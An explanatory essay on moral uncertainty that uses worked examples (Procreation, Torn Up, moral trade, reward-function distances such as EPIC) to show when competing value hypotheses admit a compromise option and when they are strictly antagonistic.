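# When competing value hypotheses can be compromised and when they are strictly antagonistic

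## What are value hypotheses, and why do they have to be combined?

A value hypothesis is a candidate account of what is valuable. Moral theories are the best-known kind. Hedonistic utilitarianism, on which pleasure is the only good, is one value hypothesis, and the view that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever good comes of it is another. An agent that is unsure about values gives several such hypotheses some credence, which is the probability it assigns to a hypothesis being right. The hypotheses often favour different actions, and the agent can perform only one, so it needs a way to turn several rankings of its options into a single choice. Moral philosophers study this problem under the name "moral uncertainty". Economists study a closely related problem, in which the members of a group disagree and the group still has to act.

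People can be certain of the facts and still be uncertain about values. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four treated bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do in either case, she may not know whether she must give it away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

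Some philosophers deny that this sort of doubt affects what Alice should do. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls externalism, the answer depends only on the true moral principles and her evidence about ordinary facts. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a diner who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better on one hypothesis and worse on neither, so it would be odd to insist that nothing counts against ordering the foie gras. If something does, her moral credences matter. This case is easy, though, because the two hypotheses do not conflict over what she should order.

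### Utilities and lotteries

Even an agent with a single value hypothesis needs more than a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill has to treat a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a complete cure the number 100, relief 90 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each average 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better for her patient.

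In decision theory, drug B is called a lottery, an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. The numbers form a utility function, and their probability-weighted average is the lottery's expected utility. Each number represents how an outcome compares with gambles over the others. Putting relief at 90 means ranking it equal to a lottery with a 95% chance of curing the patient and a 5% chance of killing them, since 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. Someone who ranked the three outcomes in the same order but put relief at −10 would have to advise Jill to gamble.

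The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. If death is set at 0 and the cure at 1, relief moves to 0.95, but every lottery keeps its place in the ranking. In general, if u is a utility function, k any positive number and c any number, then ku + c ranks all lotteries exactly as u does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the representation theorem behind this. If preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, some utility function represents them, and it is unique up to such changes of zero and unit. The same is true of temperature scales. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is meaningless on either scale, but a rise of twenty degrees is twice a rise of ten on both.

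Not every moral theory has this form. Kantian ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and it doesn't specify how many times worse one wrong is than another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, assume that every theory obeys the axioms of expected utility and concede that the assumption is awkward. Most of the mathematics of combining hypotheses still depends on it. Under that assumption, saying that a hypothesis "prefers" one option to another means only that its utility function gives the first a higher expected value.

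### An example: Procreation

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives a small example that shows most of the difficulty. Jane has decided to donate all her savings. She can fund a fertility programme, which would bring two more children into the world, contraception, which would prevent two pregnancies, or insecticide-treated nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, and anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create people even if their lives would be happy. Total utilitarianism ranks the fertility programme first and contraception last, and anti-natalism reverses them. On both views, the nets do some good, but less than the top-ranked option.

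| Where all the money goes | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Malaria nets | 3 | 3 |

Jane's savings are small compared with what the world spends on each cause, so Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that giving a cause half the money does half the good. If f, c and m are the shares of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the utility is 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism.

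We can plot Jane's options on a graph, with utility according to total utilitarianism on the horizontal axis and utility according to anti-natalism on the vertical axis. Fertility is at (10, −10) and contraception is at (−10, 10). The straight line between them runs through the origin, and the nets, at (3, 3), lie a little above and to the right of it. Points on a line between two options represent lotteries between them. For example, a 70% chance of fertility and a 30% chance of contraception gives (4, −4). Lotteries over all three options fill in a triangle, which represents everything Jane can do, as far as the two hypotheses are concerned.

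Some of these points are wasteful. At the origin both utilities are 0, and Jane could raise both to 3 by choosing the nets. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative is at least as good according to every hypothesis and better according to at least one. In Procreation the frontier runs from contraception through the nets to fertility. Jane has good reason to choose a point on it, but these points range from the best option according to anti-natalism to the best according to total utilitarianism. To settle on one, she could add up the two utilities weighted by her credences, ask what representatives of the two hypotheses would agree on if they bargained, or imagine a parliament in which their delegates vote.

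### The missing exchange rate

Nothing in the two theories makes a ten in one column of the table equal to a ten in the other. If the anti-natalist column is multiplied by ten, so that it reads −100, 100 and 30, it still describes the same hypothesis, with the same ranking of lotteries. But any method that adds the columns together will now heavily favour contraception. Utility differences can be compared within a hypothesis because they reflect its ranking of lotteries, but there is no such ranking for comparing them between hypotheses.

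Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to exchanging currencies. An agent needs an exchange rate between moral theories, but the theories do not usually come with one. Suppose one unit of total well-being, which total utilitarianism values, is treated as equal to one unit of average well-being, which average utilitarianism values. The average view will then count for almost nothing in most choices, because an act that adds a great deal to the total barely moves the average. Other rates can favor the average view too heavily. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's point that if the two theories have equal stakes in worlds of 10^100 people, the average view would prevail in almost every real decision. Philosophers have proposed several ways to set a fair rate,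 but all of them are disputed.

### My favourite theory

An agent can avoid needing an exchange rate between the hypotheses by refusing to combine them. Under the rule philosophers call "my favourite theory", it picks the hypothesis it has the most credence in and does whatever that hypothesis ranks highest. The rule is simple, and Gustafsson notes that many people live by something like it when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

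My favourite theory can look reckless. In an example from *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 75% credence in a version of utilitarianism that gives the pleasure and pain of fish no weight, on which the fish curry scores 10 and the tofu curry 5. He has 25% credence in a version that does give them weight, on which the fish curry scores −90 and the tofu curry still scores 5. If Devon follows My favourite theory, he chooses the fish. Gustafsson points out that objections of this kind assume the stakes are larger on one theory than on the other, which requires comparing the theories' units. That assumption is fairly safe in Devon's case, since both versions give human pleasure the same value. It is much harder to defend for total utilitarianism and anti-natalism.

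Another objection to the rule doesn't depend on a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism has two subtly different versions, and she gives each 30%. Both favour the killing, but the non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, so the rule forbids the killing even though her total credence in favour of it is still 60%. Jane's credences are equal, so the rule leaves her with a tie. If she noticed that total utilitarianism has two equally plausible versions, she would have 25% credence in each and 50% in anti-natalism, and all the money would go to contraception.

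Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. Under that principle, a person may have very little credence in their favourite theory. MacAskill and colleagues give the case of someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. All 98 agree with each other and disagree with utilitarianism on the choice at hand, yet under the rule the person follows utilitarianism. Gustafsson answers that if the 98 so obviously belong together, then there is a natural way to count theories after all, and the rule can adopt it. That may be right, but the rule still needs a better principle than the one he and Torpman proposed.

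Gustafsson has since abandoned My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses and knows that a new argument will soon shift its credences to 60% and 40%, though not in which direction. It must then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured hypothesis and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Under the rule, the agent takes the first option whichever way its credences shift. If either hypothesis is right, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the expected utility of this plan on each hypothesis is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the second option has an expected utility of 4 on each. An agent that follows its favourite hypothesis at every step can therefore end up with a plan that is worse on both hypotheses than an available alternative.

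### Two things called compromise

An agent that gives weight to more than one hypothesis is looking for a compromise, a word people use in two senses. One is dividing the outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues open with a case called Torn Up, in which Jane has a fortune to give away. According to one moral theory, it should go to deworming pills for distant children, and according to the other, it should go to local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should split the money in proportion to her credences, and they observe that some very large donors already do something similar. When an option can't be divided, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley, the agent can hold a lottery in which the chance of following each hypothesis equals the agent's credence in it.

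In Procreation, if Jane gives half her savings to fertility and half to contraception, the effects cancel and the division scores 0 on both hypotheses. The nets score 3 on both. They are a compromise in the other sense of the word, an option that scores higher on every hypothesis than some lottery between the hypotheses' top-scoring options. This definition needs no exchange rate between hypotheses, because it compares the option with the lottery within one hypothesis at a time. If the anti-natalist scores were multiplied by ten, the nets would still beat the even lottery on that hypothesis, by 30 to 0.

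Torn Up has no compromise option. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that a dollar does five times as much good in deworming as in soup kitchens on one theory, and the reverse on the other. If d per cent of the money goes to deworming, the theories score 100 + 4d and 500 − 4d. Each extra per cent for deworming raises the first score by 4 and lowers the second by 4, so no change in how Jane divides her fortune can raise both. Procreation does have a compromise option, even though its conflict looks worse, since the best option on each theory is worse than doing nothing on the other, which is not the case in Torn Up. The central question for an agent with conflicting value hypotheses is when a compromise option exists.

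## When are value hypotheses strictly antagonistic?

Two value hypotheses are strictly antagonistic if they rank every pair of lotteries in opposite order, except that lotteries tied on one hypothesis are also tied on the other. An agent torn between such hypotheses has no compromise option, because anything better on one hypothesis is worse on the other. Jane would be in this position in Procreation if she couldn't buy malaria nets. She could then only raise or lower the chance of fertility rather than contraception, and total utilitarianism and anti-natalism imply opposite answers about which to do.

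Suppose the hypotheses U and V have utility functions u and v, neither of which assigns the same utility to every outcome. U and V are strictly antagonistic exactly when v = −ku + c for some positive number k and some number c. This means that one utility function is the negative of the other, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero and unit.

Half of the proof is immediate. If v = −ku + c for every outcome, the same equation holds for expected utilities, so a lottery with a higher expected u always has a lower expected v.

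For the other half, suppose that U and V rank all lotteries in opposite order. Let b be the best outcome according to U and w the worst. Any outcome x falls somewhere between them, so for some probability p,

u(x) = p × u(b) + (1 − p) × u(w).

U is therefore indifferent between x and a lottery with a chance p of b and a chance 1 − p of w. V must be indifferent between them too, which means that

v(x) = p × v(b) + (1 − p) × v(w).

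As p rises from 0 to 1, u(x) rises linearly from u(w) to u(b), and v(x) falls linearly from v(w) to v(b). So v is a decreasing linear function of u, v = −ku + c. On a graph of v against u, all outcomes and all lotteries over them lie on a single downward-sloping line, so no point is above and to the right of another.

Game theorists know this result from the study of strictly competitive games, in which two players always have opposite preferences. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that every such game is zero-sum if the players' utility functions are chosen appropriately. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, could find no proof in the literature and supplied two. Their result is harder to prove than the one above because players in a game randomise independently. For example, two players who each choose heads or tails can't produce an even lottery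 between heads-heads and tails-tails without coordinating. The proofs can therefore assume opposite preferences only over the lotteries the players can produce. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the theorem to a very general class of games with infinitely many strategies. An agent with several value hypotheses chooses the whole lottery itself, so it needs only the simpler result, which Adler and colleagues mention in passing.

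The term "zero-sum" is misleading, as Abram Demski argues in the LessWrong post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*. In the game of matching pennies, Alice wins if she and Bob name the same side of a coin, and Bob wins if they name different sides. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, their utilities always add up to 1. We could equally count Alice's win as 100. Her preferences would be the same and the game just as adversarial, but the utilities would add up to 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins. Adding the players' utilities is meaningless without an exchange rate, but if we plot one player's utility against the other's, the outcomes lie on a downward-sloping line whatever units we choose.

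### Opposite rankings of sure outcomes

Two hypotheses can rank every pair of sure outcomes in opposite order and still not be strictly antagonistic. Suppose that on one hypothesis it is better for Ann to get a cake, and on the other it is better for Ben to get it. If Ann gets a share x and Ben gets the rest, the utility is √x on the first hypothesis and √(1 − x) on the second. More cake for Ann always means less for Ben, so the hypotheses rank any two different divisions in opposite order. But an even split has a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71, on each hypothesis, while a coin toss for the whole cake has an expected utility of 0.5 on each. The split is better than the coin toss on both hypotheses, which makes it a compromise option.

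The result depends on the shape of the utility functions. If they are x and 1 − x, the split and the coin toss are both worth 0.5 on each hypothesis, and the hypotheses are strictly antagonistic. If they are x² and (1 − x)², the split is worth only 0.25, and the toss is better on both hypotheses. The amount of cake and each hypothesis's ranking of the sure divisions are the same in all three versions, so a conflict over a fixed amount of cake, money or votes need not be zero-sum in utility.

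Adler and colleagues consider a definition of strict competition that covers only sure outcomes to be "of no interest". That definition is still worth guarding against for value hypotheses, because people often describe moral theories by how they rank outcomes. Two theories that disagree about every outcome look irreconcilable, but their rankings alone can't show whether they are.

### Adding a third option

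In Procreation, a third option's effect on the conflict depends on where it lies relative to the line between fertility, at (10, −10), and contraception, at (−10, 10). To locate it, we find the lottery between fertility and contraception that is exactly as good as the third option according to each hypothesis. For example, if the option scores 3 on total utilitarianism, it is as good on that hypothesis as a 65% chance of fertility and a 35% chance of contraception, since 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3.

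| Third option | Equally good chance of fertility, total utilitarianism | Equally good chance of fertility, anti-natalism | Relation between the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 65% | 65% | Strictly antagonistic |
| (−3, −3) | 35% | 65% | Opposed at the frontier |
| (3, 3) | 65% | 35% | Compromise option exists |

An option at (3, −3) is on the line. Under both hypotheses, it has the same value as the same lottery, so adding it creates no new basis for agreement.

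A third option at (−3, −3) is below the line between the two favourites. Total utilitarianism prefers a lottery between the favourites to this option if the chance of fertility is more than 35%, and anti-natalism does if the chance is less than 65%. They agree that every lottery between those limits is better than the third option, so they aren't strictly antagonistic. But ruling out the third option leaves the agent with the same conflict as before, because the Pareto frontier is still the line between the favourites and the hypotheses rank the lotteries on it in opposite orders.

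The real nets, at (3, 3), are above the line. Under total utilitarianism, they are better than any lottery with less than a 65% chance of fertility, and under anti-natalism, they are better than any lottery with more than a 35% chance. So they are better on both hypotheses than any lottery between those limits. A compromise option doesn't have to be near the middle. One at (9, −8) would also qualify, because it is better on both hypotheses than the lottery at (8.5, −8.5), which has a 92.5% chance of fertility, but it would still be very bad under anti-natalism.

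Whether two theories are strictly antagonistic can also depend on the available options. In Torn Up, the two theories' scores add up to 600 however Jane divides her fortune between deworming and soup kitchens, so the theories are strictly antagonistic over these divisions. If Jane could also burn the money, she would have an option at (0, 0) that both theories rank below every division, and the theories would be opposed only at the frontier. On both theories, helping people in need is valuable. They are strictly antagonistic over the divisions only because the budget is fixed and each dollar does the same amount of good as the last. Two hypotheses are strictly antagonistic for every set of options only if v = −ku + c holds for every possible outcome.

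Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, draws a similar distinction for AI systems that are unsure of their reward function, the rule that scores their behaviour. In one of his examples, a robot stands between two squares. One candidate reward function gives it 1 for each turn in the left square, and the other gives it 1 for each turn in the right square. Standing in the middle earns nothing on either, so the two are opposed at the frontier. Armstrong contrasts rewards like these, which only compete for a limited resource, with antagonistic ones, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarianism counts only the reduction of suffering. Even that pair is not antagonistic by the strict definition, since both views would prefer a world in which the same people suffered less. They conflict where creating happy lives also creates some suffering.

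An option is a compromise if it lies above the line between the two favourites, and judging by the sum of its rewards can mislead. In one version of Armstrong's example, the favourites are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each pair gives an option's value on the two reward functions. The robot can also reach (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7), which lie above the line and are compromises. In another version, the extra options are (1.5, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.5). These become the new favourites, and nothing lies above the line between them. Armstrong originally described this second version as negative-sum, but corrected the post after a reader pointed out in the comments that 1.5 − 0.1 is more than 0.7 + 0.5.

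### How rare is strict antagonism?

With only two outcomes, any disagreement is strict antagonism. If U prefers A to B and V prefers B to A, we can set u at 1 for A and 0 for B, and v at 0 for A and 1 for B, so that v = 1 − u. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with a graph in which the lotteries over two such options form a downward-sloping straight line, all of it on the Pareto frontier. An agent that describes its choice as "do it or don't" will therefore find strict antagonism wherever its hypotheses disagree, but some of that antagonism may disappear if the agent thinks of a third option.

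With three outcomes, strict antagonism requires a coincidence. If the third option scores 3 on total utilitarianism, it has to score exactly −3 on anti-natalism. At −2.99 it is a compromise option, and at −3.01 the hypotheses are opposed at the frontier. Each further outcome adds another equation that must hold, so with thousands of possible outcomes, strict antagonism would require thousands of such equations to hold.

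Alex Mennen relies on this kind of argument in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about combining many people's preferences in a single AI system. Mennen's version of the theorem requires some pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. Mennen defends this requirement on the ground that almost all finite sets of functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Mennen writes that even terrorists who hate your freedom care at least a little about something other than the opposite of what you care about.

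The argument needs two small corrections. First, the utility functions and the constant function must together be linearly independent, which is possible only if there are more outcomes than hypotheses. For example, the functions (1, 0) and (0, 1) over two outcomes are linearly independent, but they add up to a constant, and the hypotheses behind them are strictly antagonistic. Second, the argument assumes that nothing ties the hypotheses together. If an agent forms one hypothesis by flipping the sign of another, their utilities are opposite on every outcome by construction.

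The benefit of escaping strict antagonism may also be small. An option at (3, −2.99) is a compromise, but the combined gain is only 0.01 points on scales that run from −10 to 10. A small random change to a strictly antagonistic pair is as likely to move the third option below the line, where it is useless, as above it.

### More than two hypotheses

Several value hypotheses are jointly antagonistic if no lottery is better than another according to all of them at once. This happens exactly when the hypotheses can be given weights, none negative and not all zero, that make the weighted sum of their utilities the same for every outcome.

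Such weights rule out a unanimous improvement. If one lottery were better than another on every hypothesis, its weighted sum would be higher, but the weighted sum never changes. Conversely, if no unanimous improvement is possible, such weights must exist. Each move from one lottery to another produces a list of gains and losses, with one entry per hypothesis. These lists can be added, reversed and scaled, so together they form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through zero. By Gordan's theorem, which is given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Motzkin transposition theorem*, either one of the lists is positive in every entry, or there are non-negative weights, not all zero, under which every list adds up to zero. In the first case, some move is better on every hypothesis. In the second, the weighted sum is the same for every lottery.

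For two hypotheses, this reduces to the earlier result. If au + bv is constant and both weights are positive, then v is a negative multiple of u plus a constant. If one weight is zero, the hypothesis with the positive weight assigns everything the same value.

Three hypotheses can be jointly antagonistic even if no two of them are opposed. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cass share a cake, and only Ann's share matters on the first hypothesis, only Ben's on the second and only Cass's on the third. The shares always add up to 100%, so no division or lottery over divisions is better than another on all three hypotheses. But for any two of the hypotheses, some divisions are better than others on both. For example, moving from shares of 20%, 20% and 60% to shares of 30%, 30% and 40% is better on the first two hypotheses and worse on the third.

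A third hypothesis can also block a compromise between two others, even if it isn't antagonistic to either of them. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* mentions that any two-player game can be made part of a three-player zero-sum game by giving the third player the negative of the other two players' total. In Procreation, that would be a hypothesis on which fertility and contraception both score 0 and malaria nets score −6, perhaps because it holds that the nets do some hidden harm. The three scores now add up to 0 for every option, so no lottery is better than another on all three. But the new hypothesis isn't antagonistic to total utilitarianism, since both rank fertility above nets, or to anti-natalism, since both rank contraception above nets.

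Some of the weights in the theorem can be zero, so one strictly antagonistic pair is enough to rule out any change that is better on every hypothesis. Suppose an agent has a hundred hypotheses and two of them are strictly antagonistic. If we put suitable positive weights on those two and zero on the other ninety-eight, the weighted sum is constant. The agent may still find changes that are better on the ninety-eight and make no difference to the pair. Ruling out these changes too requires all the weights to be positive, a condition that comes from Stiemke's theorem, which is related to Gordan's.

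### Measuring opposition

Exact antagonism is rare, but the correlation between two hypotheses' utility functions could measure how close they come to it. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on either function's zero or unit. If every outcome has positive weight in the calculation, the correlation is −1 exactly when v = −ku + c.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) builds a distance on this idea, to compare reward functions directly without training an AI system on each one. The measure, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes "potential shaping", a kind of bonus that never affects which behaviour is optimal. It then takes the correlation ρ between the reward functions over a chosen spread of situations and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Reward functions that differ only in their unit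 and in shaping are at distance 0, and exact negatives are at distance 1. *STARC* (2023), a later framework for such comparisons, treats the reward functions as vectors scaled to length one and expresses the same distance as half the gap between them, with exact negatives pointing in opposite directions.

The sign of a scaling constant is easy to overlook. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes the correlation-based distance as unaffected when we multiply the quantities it compares by any real constants. Gleave and colleagues prove this only for positive constants, and it fails for negative ones. Multiplying one of two identical reward functions by −1 changes the distance from 0, which means full agreement, to 1, which means strict antagonism.

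In Procreation, if the three options count equally, the correlation between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism is about −0.94. A one-off choice involves no shaping, so the EPIC distance depends only on this correlation and is about 0.985, close to the maximum. Yet the nets are a compromise. Replacing them with an option at (−3, −3), which is no use to either side, leaves the correlation at about −0.94. The correlation doesn't distinguish a compromise from an option to avoid, because it depends on how the scores vary together over all the options and not on which options are on the frontier.

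Other changes to the example make the problem worse. If the nets scored 10 on both hypotheses, they would be as good as either favourite and the hypotheses would no longer conflict over what to choose, but the correlation would be −0.5. In the three-way cake example, the three hypotheses are jointly antagonistic, and the correlation between any two of them is also −0.5 if the outcomes are the whole cake for Ann, for Ben or for Cass. Suppose instead that Jane could also cause a disaster that scores −100 on both hypotheses. She would never choose it, so her real choice would be the same as before, but the correlation would rise from −0.94 to 0.95 and the EPIC distance would fall to about 0.16.

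Gleave and colleagues recognise that results depend on which situations the comparison covers, and they recommend including a broad spread of plausible ones. They also prove that a small distance limits how much a system can lose, as measured by one reward function, by optimising the other. A large distance does not guarantee any loss, and they note that no measure could do so in every environment, since in some environments nothing the system does makes any difference. For an agent looking for a compromise, a large distance is a sign that its hypotheses often disagree, but it does not show whether a compromise option exists.

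Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, offer a more promising approach that splits the conflict into two parts. If an option gives the two sides payoffs u and v, the shared part is (u + v)/2, which both sides receive, and the opposed part is (u − v)/2, which one side receives and the other loses. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1. If the $3 vendor takes the beach and the $1 vendor takes the airport, they earn $600 and $80, so the shared part is $340 each and the opposed part is $260 in the $3 vendor's favour. Kalai and Kalai propose that the vendors maximise the shared part and settle the opposed part as if they were playing a zero-sum game, which the $3 vendor would win by $100. The vendors would then end up with $440 and $240, which requires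 the $3 vendor to pay the other $160.

In Procreation, the shared part is 0 for fertility, 0 for contraception and 3 for the nets. This shows the advantage of the nets, which the correlation hid. However, Kalai and Kalai measure utility in money, so their two players have a common unit, whereas moral theories do not. If we multiply the anti-natalist scores by ten, which leaves anti-natalism unchanged, the shared part becomes −45 for fertility, 45 for contraception and 16.5 for the nets. Contraception would then seem to be in the common interest, although it is the worst option under total utilitarianism.

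If we only want to know whether a compromise option exists, we can avoid this problem by choosing units that make the gap between the two favourites the same size on both hypotheses, as in the original table for Procreation. The favourites then have equal shared parts, and so does every lottery between them. A third option is a compromise exactly when its shared part is higher. This choice of units doesn't commit the agent to any view about how much each hypothesis should count, because an option above the line stays above it in any units. In Torn Up, every division of the money has a shared part of 300, so none is a compromise. In Procreation, the nets are a compromise because their shared part is 3 points higher than that of the favourites.

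## What makes a compromise possible?

People whose moral views conflict can often find something to exchange. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how the meat industry treats animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria cares much less about poverty than about animals. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ.

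An agent that is unsure of its values can look for similar gains between its hypotheses, but a compromise has to pass a different test. Victoria and Paul's trade only has to improve on what each would do without a deal. Moral uncertainty, as Ord notes, has no such default, so a compromise option has to be better for both hypotheses than some lottery between their favourites. In another of Ord's cases, two people plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects, although they would achieve far more by teaming up on either one. Suppose working apart is worth 3 to each of them, and teaming up is worth 10 to the person whose project they choose and 2 to the other. Neither will join the other's project outright, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected utility of 6 for each, so they can make a deal. An agent choosing among the same three options on behalf of two hypotheses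 has no compromise option, because the coin toss is itself a lottery between the favourites, and working apart is worse than the coin toss for both hypotheses.

### A third option

In Ord's article, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity campaigning against a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one campaigning for it. If the charities are equally effective, the donations would cancel out, so the two agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

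An agent torn between Rebecca's values and Christopher's could do the same with its own money. Suppose it has $2,000, and each thousand dollars for one campaign counts as 1 on one hypothesis and −1 on the other. The favourites are then (2, −2) and (−2, 2). If a thousand dollars for Oxfam is worth q on both hypotheses, giving Oxfam all the money scores (2q, 2q), which is above the line between the favourites for any positive q. The bed nets in Procreation are a compromise for the same reason. If the two campaigns did not undo each other, the favourites would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), and Oxfam would be a compromise only if q were more than 0.5. A third cause therefore qualifies as a compromise more easily when the other two directly oppose each other.

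Repledge.com planned to arrange such trades before the 2012 US presidential election. It would have matched Republican donations against Democratic ones, sent the matched money to charities and passed on only the surplus to the party that raised more. Ord reports that the site closed before it made any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. The Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on a request for advice.

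### Several issues with different stakes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense moral theory. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the utility under total utilitarianism first and under the common-sense theory second.

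| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Total utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours the work on extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly favours letting the two die and slightly favours helping homeless people. Jenny's hypotheses are strictly antagonistic if she considers either choice alone, because she then has only two options and the hypotheses disagree about them. But if she considers both choices together, she can let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk. That combination, at (9, 9), is better on both hypotheses than any lottery between the two theories' favourite combinations that gives total utilitarianism's favourite a 5% to 95% chance.

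The compromise is possible because the two theories differ on which issue matters more. The donation accounts for 19 of the 20 points at stake under total utilitarianism, but only 1 of 20 under the common-sense theory. For the killing, the figures are reversed.

The same reasoning works for any number of issues, provided that the hypotheses disagree on all of them and that each hypothesis evaluates them independently and adds up the results. We settle each issue in favour of the hypothesis on which it has the larger share of the total stakes. Jenny's hypotheses each get 95% of what they could have, or 190% in total, whereas a lottery between their favourites always gives them exactly 100% in total. A compromise is impossible only when every issue has the same share of the stakes on both hypotheses.

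If the Sunday choice comes up every week, the two people can alternate between their projects, as Ord suggests, but this gives them the same average result as a coin toss. They can do better by bringing in another issue. For example, the person whose project they choose could redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. If the donor loses 1 and the other person gains 3, the result moves from (10, 2) to (9, 5), which is above the line between (10, 2) and (2, 10).

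Ord mentions that this kind of trade can also happen within one person. Alex badly wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about climate change. He could stay at home, but flying and paying to offset twice the carbon would be better both for him and for the climate. The flight matters a great deal to his happiness, and the offset costs him little.

### Diminishing returns

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a philanthropic example similar to the cake, half of which was worth about 0.71 of the whole on each hypothesis. James is dividing a budget between poverty and animal welfare. Suppose that on each hypothesis the first half of the money would pay for the most promising projects and do 70% of the good that the whole budget could do. An even split then has a utility of 70 out of 100 on each hypothesis, while a coin toss for the whole budget has an expected utility of 50 on each. A split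 can beat a lottery even if only one hypothesis has diminishing returns. If the other has constant returns, an even split has a utility of 70 on the first and 50 on the second, compared with 60 and 40 for a lottery with a 60% chance of giving the whole budget to the first hypothesis's favourite.

If neither hypothesis has diminishing returns, both rate splitting the budget evenly as exactly as good as tossing a coin to decide where all of it goes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that people who want to split their donations generally wouldn't be as happy with a coin toss. One explanation they consider is that these people believe in diminishing returns. That is plausible for a large foundation but less so for a small donor like Jane.

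### Goods that can be produced together

Some actions serve two causes at once. Farms that use antibiotics contribute to antibiotic resistance, which makes medicines less effective for people. *Modeling moral trade in antibiotic resistance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical grantmaker with one team for animal welfare and another for global health. A campaign against certain farming practices might help with both problems without being either team's best project. The post proposes that each team pay a share of the cost that matches how cost-effective the campaign is by that team's standard. If the campaign is 60% as cost-effective as each team requires, each can pay up to 60% of the cost, so together they can more than cover it.

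An agent with two hypotheses has a compromise option if some option scores above the line joining the best option under each hypothesis. Suppose the best animal project scores 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, the best health project scores 0 and 1, and a joint campaign scores 0.6 under both. The campaign is above the line because its two scores add up to more than 1.

### Different factual beliefs

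People also trade because they disagree about facts. One investor sells a share that another buys, and each expects to profit. It is less clear whether such a trade benefits both sides.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each of them, winning is worth 1, not fighting 0 and losing −5. If each believes he has an 85% chance of winning, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. They can't both be right. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, so if they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would prefer not to fight. At even odds, each would expect −2.

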